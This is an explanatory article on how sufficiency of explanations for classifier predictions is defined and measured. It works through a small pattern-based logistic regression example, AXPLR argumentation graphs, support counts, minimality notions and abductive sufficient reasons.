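# Sufficiency in explanations: how many supporting arguments justify a model's prediction, and how to measure it

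## Predictions, reasons and what "enough" can mean

An explanation of a machine-learning model's prediction is sufficient when the considerations it lists are enough to produce that prediction. Sufficiency is a concept in explainable AI, the field that tries to make the decisions of opaque models understandable to people. The number of supporting considerations needed depends on what "enough" means, and researchers use the word in several senses that can give different numbers for the same prediction.

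Much of this work concerns classifiers. A classifier takes an input, such as a film review, and assigns it to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "positive" and "negative". Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Logistic Regression and Text Classification*, describe one of the simplest kinds. A logistic regression model first turns the text into features, which are measurable properties such as the number of positive words it contains. Training gives each feature a weight. A positive weight makes the feature evidence for the positive class, and a negative weight makes it evidence against. To classify a new text, the model multiplies each feature value x by its weight w, adds up the results, and adds a constant b, the bias, which serves as the starting score:

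z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The score z can be any number. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts it into the probability that the text is positive. A score of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, which is the decision threshold. The model predicts "positive" above it and "negative" below it.

The textbook's example is a short film review, with weights assumed for illustration. Three positive words contribute 7.5 to the score and two negative words contribute −10. The review's length is also a feature and contributes about 2.9. The remaining terms bring the score to 0.833, which gives a probability of 0.70, so the model predicts "positive".

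A local explanation accounts for one such prediction, while a global explanation describes how the model behaves on inputs in general. Local explanations usually list units of the input and their effects. A unit that moves the score towards the predicted class is a supporting argument, and a unit that moves it away is an opposing argument (an "attacker" in argumentation theory). Whether a unit is supporting or opposing therefore depends on the prediction. If the model had classified the review as negative, its two negative words would have been the supporting arguments.

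Suppose someone explains the verdict on the film review by pointing to "great", "nice" and "enjoyable". Most people would accept that explanation. But without the length term the score would be −2.1 and the verdict would be "negative", so the explanation omits something the model needed to reach its verdict. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, give the standard names for the two qualities involved. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning process. Their worst case is a judge who sees a prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and believes the explanation gives the model's real reasons. They argue that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because people who already understood the model would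 not need the explanation. They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree.

Sufficiency also differs from necessity. Suppose a spam filter flags messages that contain "lottery" or "inheritance", and no others. If a message contains both words, "lottery" is sufficient for the flag because the filter flags every message that contains it. It is not necessary, because the filter would still flag the message without it. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) consider both sufficient reasons and contrastive reasons, which are sets of inputs that can be changed to alter the prediction. In this example, altering the prediction requires changing both words.

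### A classifier small enough to check by hand

*Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2022) uses a logistic regression model whose features are text patterns. The GrASP algorithm finds patterns in the training texts that help distinguish the two classes. A pattern can require a particular word or any word of a certain kind, and it can allow gaps between words. Each feature is 1 if the text contains the pattern and 0 otherwise, so a matched pattern contributes exactly its weight.

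Their illustration is the sentence "There is nothing better than hot sausages of this restaurant". It matches four patterns:

| Unit | Words matched | Contribution to "positive" |
|---|---|---|
| p1: "nothing" followed by a positive word | "nothing better" | −0.9 |
| p2: "nothing" | "nothing" | −0.4 |
| p3: a positive word | "better" | +1.2 |
| p4: "hot sausages" | "hot sausages" | +0.5 |
| Bias | none | −0.1 |
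| Total score | | 0.3 |

The sigmoid of 0.3 is 0.574, so the model narrowly predicts "positive". It also predicts "positive" when the total is exactly 0. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume that only these four patterns can affect the total, even if the sentence changes.

Patterns p3 and p4 support the prediction, while p1, p2 and, slightly, the bias oppose it. An explanation that ranks the patterns by contribution puts p3, the word "better", at the top. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni think this is misleading because "better" follows "nothing" and p1 cancels most of what p3 adds. In their view, "hot sausages" is what really makes the model answer "positive". Every number in the ranked list is correct, but they object to its plausibility, because a list that treats the patterns as unrelated is hard to reconcile with how a person reads the sentence.

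### Four choices behind every count

*Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) showed that 26 existing explanation methods all work by simulating the removal of features. Three decisions specify each method: how to remove a feature, what aspect of the model's behaviour to observe, and how to summarise the results. Counting supporting arguments requires four decisions. The first is what a single unit is, which the framework takes as given. The decisions about removal and behaviour carry over directly, and the decision about how to summarise becomes a choice between two meanings of "minimal".

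#### What one unit is

In text, a unit may be a word, a pair of words, a phrase or a whole sentence. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) illustrates these options with a fact-checking case about the Rodney King riots. Single words such as "USA" and "California" do not show how the claim and the evidence fit together, but pairing the phrase "the most populous county in the USA" in one text with "Los Angeles County" in the other does. Small units can also lose their context. In a movie review example from *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability* (2020), using the whole sentence as the unit preserves the information that "worst" describes the villain, not the screenplay or story-line.

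The result for the sausage sentence depends on the choice of unit. If the units are patterns, dropping p3 lowers the score by 1.2. If they are words, dropping "better" also removes p1, which needs a positive word to match, and the score falls by only 0.3, to 0. A score of 0 still counts as "positive" here, but it would be "negative" under the rule in Jurafsky and Martin's chapter, which requires a probability above 0.5. If the phrase "nothing better" is one unit, its three patterns add up to −0.1, so the phrase as a whole opposes the prediction. This last choice best supports Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's reading, in which "hot sausages" accounts for the prediction.

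Images raise the same problem. *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (Telnoff, Boros and colleagues, 2026) explains a classifier of scanned documents with LIME, a method that hides random combinations of image regions and fits a simple model to the classifier's responses. The study varies only how the page is divided into regions. When the regions followed the boxes of printed text, repeated runs ranked them in nearly the same order, with an average rank correlation of 0.93, compared with 0.43 for Quickshift, a standard method of dividing up natural photographs. The gain probably comes partly from having fewer regions to rank, since a plain four-by-four grid that ignored the text boxes reached 0.98. It is harder to explain in this way why the document-aware regions exposed the classifier's reliance on identification codes printed on the pages, a known flaw of the dataset. The standard regions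 often obscured this reliance, so an explanation could highlight something plausible, such as the table on an invoice, and still miss the code.

#### What happens to everything left out

To test whether a set of units is enough, one has to do something with the rest of the input. Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, sort earlier methods by what they do with it:

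- Baseline methods replace the rest with fixed neutral values, such as the mask token that some language models learn to treat as a blank.
- Probabilistic methods draw the rest at random from some distribution and require the prediction to hold with at least a given probability.
- Robust methods require the prediction to hold for every value the rest could take within a given domain.

The robust test is the most demanding. A set that passes it also passes the baseline test for any baseline inside the domain, while a set that passes with one baseline may fail with another. In all of these tests, mixing real values with substituted ones can produce inputs unlike any in the training data, and the model's output on them may be weak evidence of how it handled the original input.

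A measure of sufficiency must also specify how to treat opposing arguments. A baseline test that blanks out everything outside the set removes the opposing arguments along with the unused supporting ones, which makes it easier for the set to justify the prediction. The support count keeps the opposing arguments in place. It is the smallest number of supporting arguments that together outweigh all the opposing ones and the starting score.

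#### What must be preserved

The weakest requirement is that the predicted class stay the same. A stronger one is that its probability stay close to the original, and the strongest is that the probabilities of all classes (the output distribution) stay close. With two classes, the last two requirements are equivalent because one probability determines the other. With three, the second can be met without the third. For example, a change from 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 keeps the predicted class and its probability but swaps the probabilities of the other two classes.

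Chowdhury and Manocha (2026), in *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces*, make this distinction for language models that write out intermediate steps before answering. A subset of steps is answer-sufficient if the model, given only those steps, still produces the same answer. It is distribution-sufficient if the model's probabilities over answers also stay within a tolerance ε of the originals, on some chosen measure of the distance between distributions. Anyone can test answer-sufficiency without access to the model's probabilities, but it is coarse, since two subsets can yield the same answer with very different confidence.

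#### What "minimal" means

The complete input is always sufficient for its own prediction, so a sufficient set is informative mainly when it is small. "As small as possible" can mean two things. A sufficient set is subset-minimal if dropping any one member makes it insufficient. It is smallest, or cardinality-minimal, if no other sufficient set has fewer members.

Take a model with three supporting arguments, A worth 2, B worth 1 and C worth 1, and a bias of −1.5. Unused arguments contribute nothing, and a total of 0 or more gives the predicted class. Then:

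- A alone gives 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is enough.
- B and C together give 1 + 1 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is also enough.
- B alone, or C alone, gives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, which is not.

The set of B and C is subset-minimal, because neither can be removed, but it is not the smallest sufficient set, because A alone is sufficient. The set of A and B is sufficient but not minimal in either sense, since B is superfluous. This prediction therefore needs one supporting argument if "minimal" means smallest, but a method that guarantees only subset-minimality could correctly return two. Bassan, Huang and Katz make the point with a logical rule of the same shape, "x₁, or both x₂ and x₃". Every smallest set is subset-minimal, but the converse is false. The difference also arises in neural networks, and *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (2026) shows a subset-minimal and a cardinality-minimal (smallest)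 explanation side by side for one type of network.

The number of arguments needed also depends on what has to be preserved. With all three arguments present, the score is 2.5 and the probability is 0.92. If only the class has to stay the same, A alone is enough, although the probability drops to 0.62. If the probability has to stay within 0.1 of the original, all three are needed, because A and B together give 0.82, a drop of slightly more than 0.1 before rounding.

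Methods often look for subset-minimal sets because the smallest sets are harder to find. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026), which deals with linear models, notes that finding a minimum-size explanation generally means searching among all the subset-minimal ones. A procedure that needs less computation starts from the full set and deletes one unit at a time as long as the prediction holds. Chowdhury and Manocha prove that this ends in a set from which no single remaining step can be removed, but they state that a smaller set may exist. In the example above, deleting A first leaves B and C, and the procedure stops there. Their version makes the least harmful deletion first, which would find A here but is not guaranteed to find the smallest set in general.

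A prediction can also have more than one smallest sufficient set of reasons. Bassan, Huang and Katz consider a majority vote among an odd number of yes-or-no inputs. If all the inputs are "yes", any bare majority of them is enough to fix the outcome, and no smaller group is. There are 10 such majorities with five inputs and 352,716 with 21. For a given number of inputs, they are all the same size, so the minimum number of reasons is well defined even though many different sets of reasons reach it.

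## Counting supporting arguments against opposing ones

The support count comes from Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, who wanted to know how many supporting arguments, on average, their classifier needs to make a prediction. They asked because an explanation shown to a user has room for only a limited number of items. Their method, AXPLR (pronounced "ax-plore"), arranges the matched patterns in a graph before counting, because a flat list of pattern weights ignores relations between patterns.

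The graph is a variant of a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework, or QBAF. A QBAF consists of arguments, each with a starting score, and links that show which arguments support or attack others. A rule called a gradual semantics calculates each argument's final strength from its starting score and the strengths of the arguments that support or attack it.

### From matched patterns to a graph

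AXPLR starts by turning every matched pattern into an argument. The argument's starting score is the size of the pattern's weight, and the weight's sign determines which class the argument supports. The bias becomes the default argument, whose final strength gives the model's prediction. In the sausage sentence, "better" (1.2) and "hot sausages" (0.5) support the positive class, while "nothing better" (0.9), "nothing" (0.4) and the default argument (0.1) support the negative class.

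The links depend on how specific the patterns are. One pattern is more specific than another if every text that matches it also matches the other, but not the other way round. Any text with "nothing" followed by a positive word contains both "nothing" and a positive word, so "nothing better" is more specific than both "nothing" and "better". "Hot sausages" is unrelated to the other three. AXPLR links each pattern to the nearest patterns that are more or less specific than it. The link is a support if the two patterns favour the same class and an attack if they favour different ones.

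Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni were unsure whether a link should point from the specific pattern to the general one or the reverse, so they defined two graphs. In the top-down graph, specific patterns act on more general ones, and the most general act on the default argument. In the bottom-up graph, general patterns act on more specific ones, and the most specific act on the default argument.

A single formula then gives the final strength σ of any argument a:

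σ(a) = τ(a) + Σ σ(b)/ν(b) − Σ σ(c)/ν(c)

Here τ(a) is the starting score of a, b runs over the supporters of a, and c runs over its attackers. The out-degree ν(b) is the number of arguments b supports or attacks, so an argument that acts on two others passes half its strength to each. Because the graph has no loops, the calculation can start with the arguments that nothing acts on and work up to the default argument.

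In the top-down graph for the sausage sentence, nothing acts on "nothing better", so its strength stays at 0.9. It acts on two arguments and passes 0.45 to each:

- "nothing" rises to 0.4 + 0.45 = 0.85
- "better" falls to 1.2 − 0.45 = 0.75
- "hot sausages" stays at 0.5
- the default argument ends at 0.1 + 0.85 − 0.75 − 0.5 = −0.3

The division ensures that every weight reaches the default argument exactly once. Without it, the 0.9 of "nothing better" would enter the sum twice, the default argument would end at +0.6, and the graph would predict the negative class where the model predicts the positive one. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni prove that the default argument's final strength equals the model's score, apart from the sign, so the graph yields the same class and probability as the logistic regression on every input.

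The default argument started on the negative side, so a strength of −0.3 means that the prediction is positive. This makes the graph awkward to read, because it still shows "nothing", a negative pattern, supporting a default argument that is now positive. AXPLR therefore flips every argument whose strength is negative by switching its class, reversing the sign of its starting score and relabelling the links to match. After flipping, the default argument starts at −0.1 and ends at 0.3 in favour of "positive", with "better" and "hot sausages" supporting it and "nothing" attacking it.

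Patterns can also switch between opposing and supporting a verdict. If "nothing better" had a weight of −0.7 instead of −0.9, its strength in the bottom-up graph would be 0.7 + 0.4 − 1.2 = −0.1, and the phrase would weakly support the positive verdict.

Flipping also makes the graph behave more like a debate. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni checked the graphs with and without flipping against eleven properties from the argumentation literature, such as the requirement that an argument with attackers and no supporters end up weaker than it began. The flipped graphs satisfy nine and the unflipped graphs only three. The two properties that still fail after flipping compare sets of attackers or supporters by strength alone, but in AXPLR an argument's effect also depends on how many other arguments it attacks or supports.

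The last step turns the graph into a readable explanation. A shallow explanation lists only the strongest arguments that directly support or attack the default argument. In a deep explanation, the reader can expand each listed argument to see what supports or attacks it.

### The smallest number that tips the score

With the graph in place, the support count is the smallest k for which some set of k direct supporters of the default argument satisfies

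starting score + strengths of the k supporters − strengths of all the attackers > 0

Supporters outside the set contribute nothing, while every attacker stays in.

One can find k by sorting the supporters from strongest to weakest and adding them one at a time until the total score passes 0. This works because the starting score and the attackers are the same whichever supporters one picks, so the best set of any given size is the one with the largest total strength. If the three strongest supporters fall short, for example, no other three can succeed. With 20 supporters, this method takes at most 20 additions, whereas there are more than a million subsets to check.

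A value of k always exists when the default argument's final strength is above 0, because adding all the supporters gives that strength. The value is 0 if the starting score outweighs the attackers without any supporters.

Strictly, the formula divides each strength by the argument's out-degree, as before. This doesn't change the result for the verdict itself, because an argument that acts directly on the default argument acts on nothing else. It can matter when counting how many supporters a pattern lower down in the graph needs to stay on its side.

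### One sentence, three groupings

The sausage sentence has a support count for the flat list and for each of the two graphs. Each running total begins with the starting score minus all the attackers, then adds supporters from strongest to weakest.

| Grouping | Opposing | Supporting | Running total | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | "nothing better" 0.9, "nothing" 0.4 | "better" 1.2, "hot sausages" 0.5 | −1.4, −0.2, 0.3 | 2 |
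| Top-down | "nothing" 0.85 | "better" 0.75, "hot sausages" 0.5 | −0.95, −0.2, 0.3 | 2 |
| Bottom-up | "nothing better" 0.1 | "hot sausages" 0.5 | −0.2, 0.3 | 1 |

The bottom-up count is lower because "better" no longer supports the verdict directly and instead attacks the phrase "nothing better". "Nothing" supports that phrase, so the phrase has a strength of 0.9 + 0.4 − 1.2 = 0.1. "Hot sausages" then has almost no opposing strength to outweigh.

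This agrees with how Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni read the sentence. The model adds the same five numbers under every grouping, and the total is always 0.3. The groupings put the brackets in different places, and k counts what is left outside them. The result therefore doesn't show that the model needs only one argument or that the other groupings overcount. A support count depends on both the prediction and the way the sum is divided into arguments, so counts from different groupings are not comparable.

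Splitting an argument's strength equally among the arguments it acts on is another such choice. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni acknowledge that this is an assumption, since the logistic regression itself contains no such strengths, and they call their method intentionally approximate for that reason. In the sausage sentence, the top-down count k is 2 however the 0.9 of "nothing better" is divided between "nothing" and "better". But if "hot sausages" were worth 0.6, k would be 1 if the whole 0.9 went to "better" and 2 under the equal split.

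Splitting can also produce totals that the model could never reach. Without the share for "better", the top-down sum is −0.1 − 0.85 + 0.5 = −0.45. No combination of the four patterns gives that score, because all the weights are multiples of 0.1. Deleting the word "better" from the sentence would leave a score of 0. The top-down count therefore divides up the score the model gave to this sentence but does not predict the score of an edited one.

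### Counts on three datasets

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni measured k on classifiers for three tasks: detecting spam text messages, telling positive from negative Amazon clothing reviews, and telling genuine from fake hotel reviews. The fourth column below shows the average number of patterns per text that act directly on the default argument, derived from their figures for the links in each graph.

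| Dataset | Test texts | Accuracy | Direct patterns, top-down / bottom-up | Supporters needed to cover 80% of texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SMS Spam Collection | 1,115 | 97.5% | 3.3 / 5.5 | 4–6 if the verdict flips to "spam"; usually 0 otherwise |
| Amazon Clothes | 10,000 | 83.6% | 4.9 / 9.0 | about 1–3 |
| Deceptive Hotel Reviews | 320 | 85.3% | 13.8 / 13.3 | 3–4 |

In the spam model, the default argument favours "not spam" with a starting score of 5.8, far above the weight of any single pattern. This is probably partly because 87% of the messages in the collection are not spam. An ordinary message therefore needs no supporting arguments, because the default outweighs the arguments against it. An explanation could accurately list the patterns that favour "not spam", but the verdict did not depend on them. A spam verdict has to overcome the 5.8, and messages classed as spam matched about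 35 patterns on average, compared with fewer than 6 for ordinary messages correctly classed as "not spam". In the other two models the default is only 0.26 and 0.69, so a verdict in either direction usually needs some evidence.

On the spam and clothing data, the bottom-up graph needed more supporters than the top-down graph, the reverse of the sausage sentence. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni attribute this to the number of patterns acting directly on the default argument. Both datasets had more specific patterns than general ones, so the bottom-up graph spread the support over more arguments and each carried less of it. The link counts support this explanation. For spam that the model caught, about 21 patterns acted directly on the default in the bottom-up graph, compared with 8 or 9 in the top-down graph. On the hotel reviews, where the paper reports no such gap in k, the two numbers are nearly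 equal. Neither graph consistently needs fewer supporters, since the bottom-up graph merged arguments in the sausage sentence but multiplied them in the spam messages.

For patterns lower in the graph, one supporting argument was usually enough to explain the pattern's side, and patterns that had not flipped mostly needed none. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni conclude that showing one or two supporting arguments at that level is acceptable when space is limited.

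These figures cover 80% of texts. The other 20% need more supporters, possibly many more. The counts also include the model's mistakes, which make up 1,638 of the 10,000 clothing reviews. A small k shows that a few patterns were enough to decide the prediction, which can happen even when the prediction is wrong.

### Two experiments with readers

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni also tested their explanations on people recruited through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk. One experiment measured plausibility, using 500 clothing reviews and 500 text messages that the model had classified with a probability above 0.9. People rated the patterns, or phrases that matched them, on a five-point scale from one class to the other. The researchers considered an explanation more plausible when its scores correlated more closely with these ratings.

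For clothing reviews, the flat list reached correlations of 0.50 to 0.53. The strengths of the direct arguments reached 0.63 to 0.69 in the top-down graph and 0.60 to 0.63 in the bottom-up graph. The ratings for text messages are of little use because people hardly agreed on whether a word such as "call" was a sign of spam. The clothing result supports taking relations between patterns into account, but it does not favour the bottom-up graph, even though that graph gave the more intuitive answer for the sausage sentence.

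The other experiment tested whether explanations help people tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones. A hundred people judged reviews first unaided, then after a tutorial with explanations, and finally with explanations beside each review. Their average scores started between 5.2 and 5.7 out of 10, did not improve significantly after the tutorial, and rose to between 6.6 and 6.8 with explanations beside the reviews. Flat lists, shallow and deep AXPLR explanations, and word highlights from a different kind of classifier all helped about equally.

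Neither experiment tested whether k arguments satisfy a reader. In the plausibility experiment, people rated items one at a time, and in the hotel experiment, every explanation started from ten words or patterns, whatever k was. Testing this would require showing people fewer than k arguments, exactly k, and more than k, and comparing their responses, because the number of arguments it takes to tip the model's score need not be the number a person can use.

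### Sufficiency without weights

AXPLR lets a strong supporter make up for any number of weak attackers. Older work on argumentation has no such trade-off because it doesn't assign strengths to arguments. An abstract argumentation framework contains only arguments and attacks, and an argument is acceptable if other acceptable arguments attack each of its attackers.

Borg and Bex (2020), in *Necessary and Sufficient Explanations in Abstract Argumentation*, define sufficiency for such frameworks. A set of arguments is sufficient for accepting an argument A if it meets three conditions:

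- Every member bears on A, directly or through a chain of attacks.
- No member attacks another.
- Together, the members defend A against all its attackers, which means that they attack each of them.

An argument is necessary for A if no defensible set of arguments can include A without it.

In the paper's main example, B attacks A, and both C and E attack B. C and D attack each other, F attacks E, and F and G attack each other. C alone is sufficient for A, since it attacks B and defends itself against D. E and G together are also sufficient, because E attacks B and G defends E against F. Both sets are subset-minimal, but C alone is the smallest, and none of the three arguments is necessary for A. (One of the paper's examples also lists E alone as sufficient, which does not fit the paper's proof that every sufficient set defends its members.) Accepting B takes both D, to counter C, and F,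 to counter E, so both are necessary.

The size of a sufficient set here depends on which attackers each defender can counter. A second independent attacker may require a second defender even if its attack is weak, whereas in AXPLR a weak attacker may leave k unchanged. Both approaches keep all the opposing arguments, and neither requires support when there is no opposition. An argument with no attackers needs no defenders, much as a "not spam" verdict needs no supporters.

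By contrast, accepting any one direct attacker of an argument is enough to reject the argument, so the burden on the two sides is unequal. In a logistic regression, the only such imbalance comes from the bias.

### Explaining a change of verdict

*Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation* (Kampik, Čyras and Ruiz Alarcón, 2025) explains why a verdict changed after new information came in. It compares a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF) before and after an update and looks for the changes that reversed the ranking of two arguments.

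Their example is a decision to buy or sell a commodity. "Buy" starts with a score of 1 and "sell" with 5. A market condition, a, has strength 1, supports buying and attacks selling. Strengths add up without the division that AXPLR uses, so "buy" ends at 2, "sell" ends at 4, and the decision is to sell. Then the starting score of a rises to 2, and two new arguments appear. One, e, has a starting score of 3 and attacks selling. The other, d, weakens a by 1 and strengthens e by 1. Now "buy" ends at 2 and "sell" at 0.

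Kampik and colleagues distinguish three kinds of explanation for the switch:

- **Sufficient:** making these changes alone, without the others, is enough to disturb the ranking. The addition of e is sufficient, since it gives 2 for buying and 1 for selling. The change to a is also sufficient, because it produces a tie at 3 and selling no longer leads.
- **Counterfactual:** the changes are sufficient, and undoing them while keeping the others restores the old ranking. This holds for e, because without it selling leads again by 4 to 2. It does not hold for a, because undoing that change leaves a tie at 1.
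- **Necessary:** the ranking could not have changed without at least one of these changes. The pair of a and e is necessary in this sense, though neither is necessary alone.

The smallest sufficient set has one member, which could be either a or e, although only e passes the counterfactual test. Adding to a sufficient set can also make it insufficient. In this example, the change to a is sufficient by itself, but adding d as well cancels its effect. This cannot happen with a support count, because adding another supporter can only raise the total.

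Kampik and colleagues offer definitions, proofs and working software. They did not evaluate the approach in a real application, and say they do not yet see a way to do so, because such uses of QBAFs are still at an early stage.

### Debates and contrasts

Both AXPLR and the buy-or-sell example start from a graph that someone can write down, but a neural network that classifies images does not come with one. In *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers*, Kori, Rago and Toni (2025) generate the arguments by training two software agents to debate. One agent argues for the class the classifier predicted and the other for the runner-up. They take turns contributing one visual feature at a time, and each feature either supports or attacks the prediction.

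Each agent classifies the other's contributions by its own confidence in the prediction. If a new feature raises that confidence, the agent counts it as a support, and otherwise as an attack. Kori and colleagues illustrate this with two people choosing a pizzeria, where one mentions pineapple on the pizza as an objection and the other takes it as a recommendation. When agents can disagree like this, the number of supporting arguments depends on whose classification one uses.

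The debate ends when the agents agree or when new features differ too little from earlier ones. Its length doesn't show how many supporting arguments are needed, because the procedure doesn't search for the fewest features sufficient for the prediction. One of the evaluation measures resembles a sufficiency test. It measures how often a stand-in classifier that sees only the features from the debate reproduces the original classifier's prediction. Those features come from both sides, so they include some opposing evidence, but only what the opposing agent raised. In experiments on photographs of animals and human faces, Kori and colleagues found the debates more faithful to the classifiers than conventional explanations.

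The runner-up class also matters because, with three or more classes, an argument can favour the predicted class over one rival but not over another. With only two classes, whatever opposes one supports the other. *Contrastive Explanations in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Frameworks* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an animal that has stripes and eats plants. Its stripes explain why it is classified as "zebra" rather than "horse", and its diet explains why it is classified as "zebra" rather than "tiger". The paper scores an argument for such a contrast by subtracting its influence on one class from its influence on the other.

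The test used a neural network that sorts criminal defendants into low, medium and high risk. It had a racial bias deliberately built in by moving many African-American defendants in the training data to a higher risk category. For one defendant rated "medium", changing only the recorded race changed the rating to "low". Race had the weakest influence of the eight inputs in an ordinary explanation of "medium" (−0.02), but the strongest in an explanation of why the rating was "medium" rather than "low" (0.28). Across 141 similar cases, the average importance rank of race was 5.2 in the ordinary explanations and 2.6 in the "rather than" explanations, where 1 is the most important.

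Yin and colleagues' result affects support counts, although they do not count arguments themselves. In the ordinary explanation, race would fall just on the opposing side and so be left out of a list of supporting arguments, but it would come first in that list when the prediction is contrasted with "low". Anyone reporting a support count for a model with several classes should therefore name the rival class.

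### Should every opposing argument stay in?

The rule that every attacker stays in, while unused supporters drop out, needs a defence.

If the attackers in the sausage sentence disappeared too, only the starting score of −0.1 would be left to overcome in the flat list, and either "better" or "hot sausages" could do that alone. The count would fall to 1, the same as if the sentence had never contained "nothing". With the attackers in place, "better" falls short by 0.2. An explanation that names only "better" leaves out this part of how the model weighed the sentence.

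Keeping the opposing patterns in the count also gives a kind of guarantee. Suppose the k chosen supporters in the flat list stay fixed, while any of the other matched patterns can drop out of the sum. The total is lowest when all the opposing patterns stay and all the unused supporters drop out, which is the case the count tests. The chosen supporters are therefore enough to justify the prediction whichever of the other patterns drop out. A guaranteed sufficient reason is stricter, since it must also hold if patterns absent from the text were to appear.

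A more lenient rule can go wrong, as the example from Kampik and colleagues shows. The change to a qualifies as a sufficient explanation only because the test leaves out d, which cancels that change in the updated graph.

However, the rule is lopsided because it compares a few selected supporters with all the attackers, even though the model made its prediction with every supporter present. The attackers' total also depends on how the arguments are arranged. In the sausage sentence, it is 1.3 in the flat list, 0.85 in the top-down graph and 0.1 in the bottom-up graph, because each graph sets some patterns against others before the count begins. Someone who adopts the rule for its strictness can therefore lose most of that strictness through the choice of graph.

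A more practical problem is that k mixes the strength of the opposition with how the support is distributed, and it does not track confidence. A verdict that needs more arguments can be much safer than one that needs fewer. Suppose a spam filter starts with a score of −5.8 and nothing else opposes a "spam" verdict. A message with ten supporting patterns worth 1 each ends at 4.2, a probability of 0.985, and has a k of 6. A message with a single supporting pattern worth 6 ends at 0.2, a probability of 0.55, and has a k of 1.

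This is a reason to show the attackers rather than drop them. Someone who sees only "better" and "hot sausages" cannot tell why the explanation needs both. AXPLR can list evidence against a verdict as well as evidence for it. For the sausage sentence, a flat explanation that lists both would set "better" and "hot sausages", which total 1.7, against "nothing better", "nothing" and the bias, which total 1.4.

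## Reasons that guarantee the prediction

The support count for the sausage sentence allows for matched patterns dropping out, but not for new patterns appearing. A guaranteed sufficient reason is a set of input values that fixes the prediction whatever values the other inputs take, so it holds even if new patterns appear.

To state this exactly, let f be a classifier, x the input whose prediction needs explaining, and S a subset of the input features. For any other possible input z, let (x_S; z_rest) be the mixed input that takes its values from x for the features in S and from z for all the others. Then S is a guaranteed sufficient reason for f(x) if

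f(x_S; z_rest) = f(x) for every possible z

If there are n binary features and S fixes s of them, the condition must hold for all 2^(n−s) mixed inputs, so a single exception violates it.

### From circuit design to classifiers

The idea comes from logic. An implicant of a yes-or-no formula is a combination of conditions that makes the formula true regardless of everything else. It is a prime implicant if dropping any one condition removes that guarantee. *Sufficient reasons for classifier decisions in the presence of constraints* (2021) recounts that engineers use prime implicants to simplify circuits, and reliability analysts use them to find the smallest combinations of events that could make a system fail. A classifier with on/off inputs and two classes is a yes-or-no formula, so the same concept applies to its predictions.

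*A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers* (Shih, Choi and Darwiche, 2018) explains the decisions of classifiers that compute the probability of a class from a set of features. The method compiles the classifier into a decision diagram, a flowchart that tests one feature at a time and reaches the same decision as the classifier on every input. It then extracts PI-explanations from the diagram. These are minimal sets of features that, once fixed, make all the others irrelevant to the decision.

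The running example is a classifier that admits a student if the probability of admission is at least 0.5. It uses four features, which are work experience, whether this is a first application, the entrance exam and grades. A student with a plus on all four has a probability of 0.997. Work experience and good grades are enough to guarantee admission, because the probability is still 0.906 with a minus on the other two.

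Compiling a classifier can produce a diagram exponentially larger than the original. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) avoids this step by using abduction, which is reasoning from an observation to hypotheses that would account for it. Here the observation is the prediction, the hypotheses are the input values, and the background theory is the model, written as a set of constraints. This is why guaranteed sufficient reasons are also called abductive explanations. To test a chosen set of input values, an automated solver looks for an input that shares them but gets a different prediction. If none exists, the chosen values guarantee the prediction. The method works for any model that can be written in a form the solver accepts, including many neural networks.

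*On The Reasons Behind Decisions* (Darwiche and Hirth, 2020) introduced the name "sufficient reason" for PI-explanations. In its version of the admissions example, the classifier admits anyone who passed the entrance exam and has at least one of a previous application, good grades or work experience. Greg passed the exam, has applied before and has work experience, but his grades are poor. His admission has two sufficient reasons. One is passing the exam together with his previous application, and the other is passing the exam together with his work experience. Susan passed the exam and has good grades, but she is a first-time applicant with no work experience, so the only sufficient reason for her admission is passing the exam together with her grades.

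Darwiche and Hirth use the term "sufficient reason" only for a set that guarantees the prediction and has no unnecessary members. Later authors often use it for any set that guarantees the prediction and treat minimality as a separate property.

### Removing one input at a time

Ignatiev and colleagues find a subset-minimal reason by deletion. They start with every input fixed, then free one input at a time, leaving it free only if the solver confirms that the prediction still holds. This takes one check per input.

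The sausage sentence illustrates this if the four patterns are treated as independent on/off inputs. Because the model is linear, the worst case can be found without a solver. It occurs when every free opposing pattern is present and every free supporting pattern is absent.

| Pattern to free | Patterns still fixed | Lowest possible score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1, "nothing better" | p2, p3, p4 | 0.3 | free |
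| p2, "nothing" | p3, p4 | 0.3 | free |
| p3, "better" | p4 | −0.9 | fixed |
| p4, "hot sausages" | p3 | −0.2 | fixed |

The remaining reason consists of "better" and "hot sausages", so its size is 2, the same as the support count for the flat list. The two numbers are equal because both opposing patterns are already present, so freeing them cannot make the score worse.

The support count and the size of the reason can differ when the model has patterns that the sentence does not match. Suppose the word "bland" is an opposing pattern worth −0.6. The sentence doesn't contain it, so the score is still 0.3 and the support count is still 2. But a text that contained "bland" along with the other four patterns would score −0.3. "Better" and "hot sausages" therefore no longer guarantee a positive verdict, and the reason must also include the absence of "bland", which raises its size to 3.

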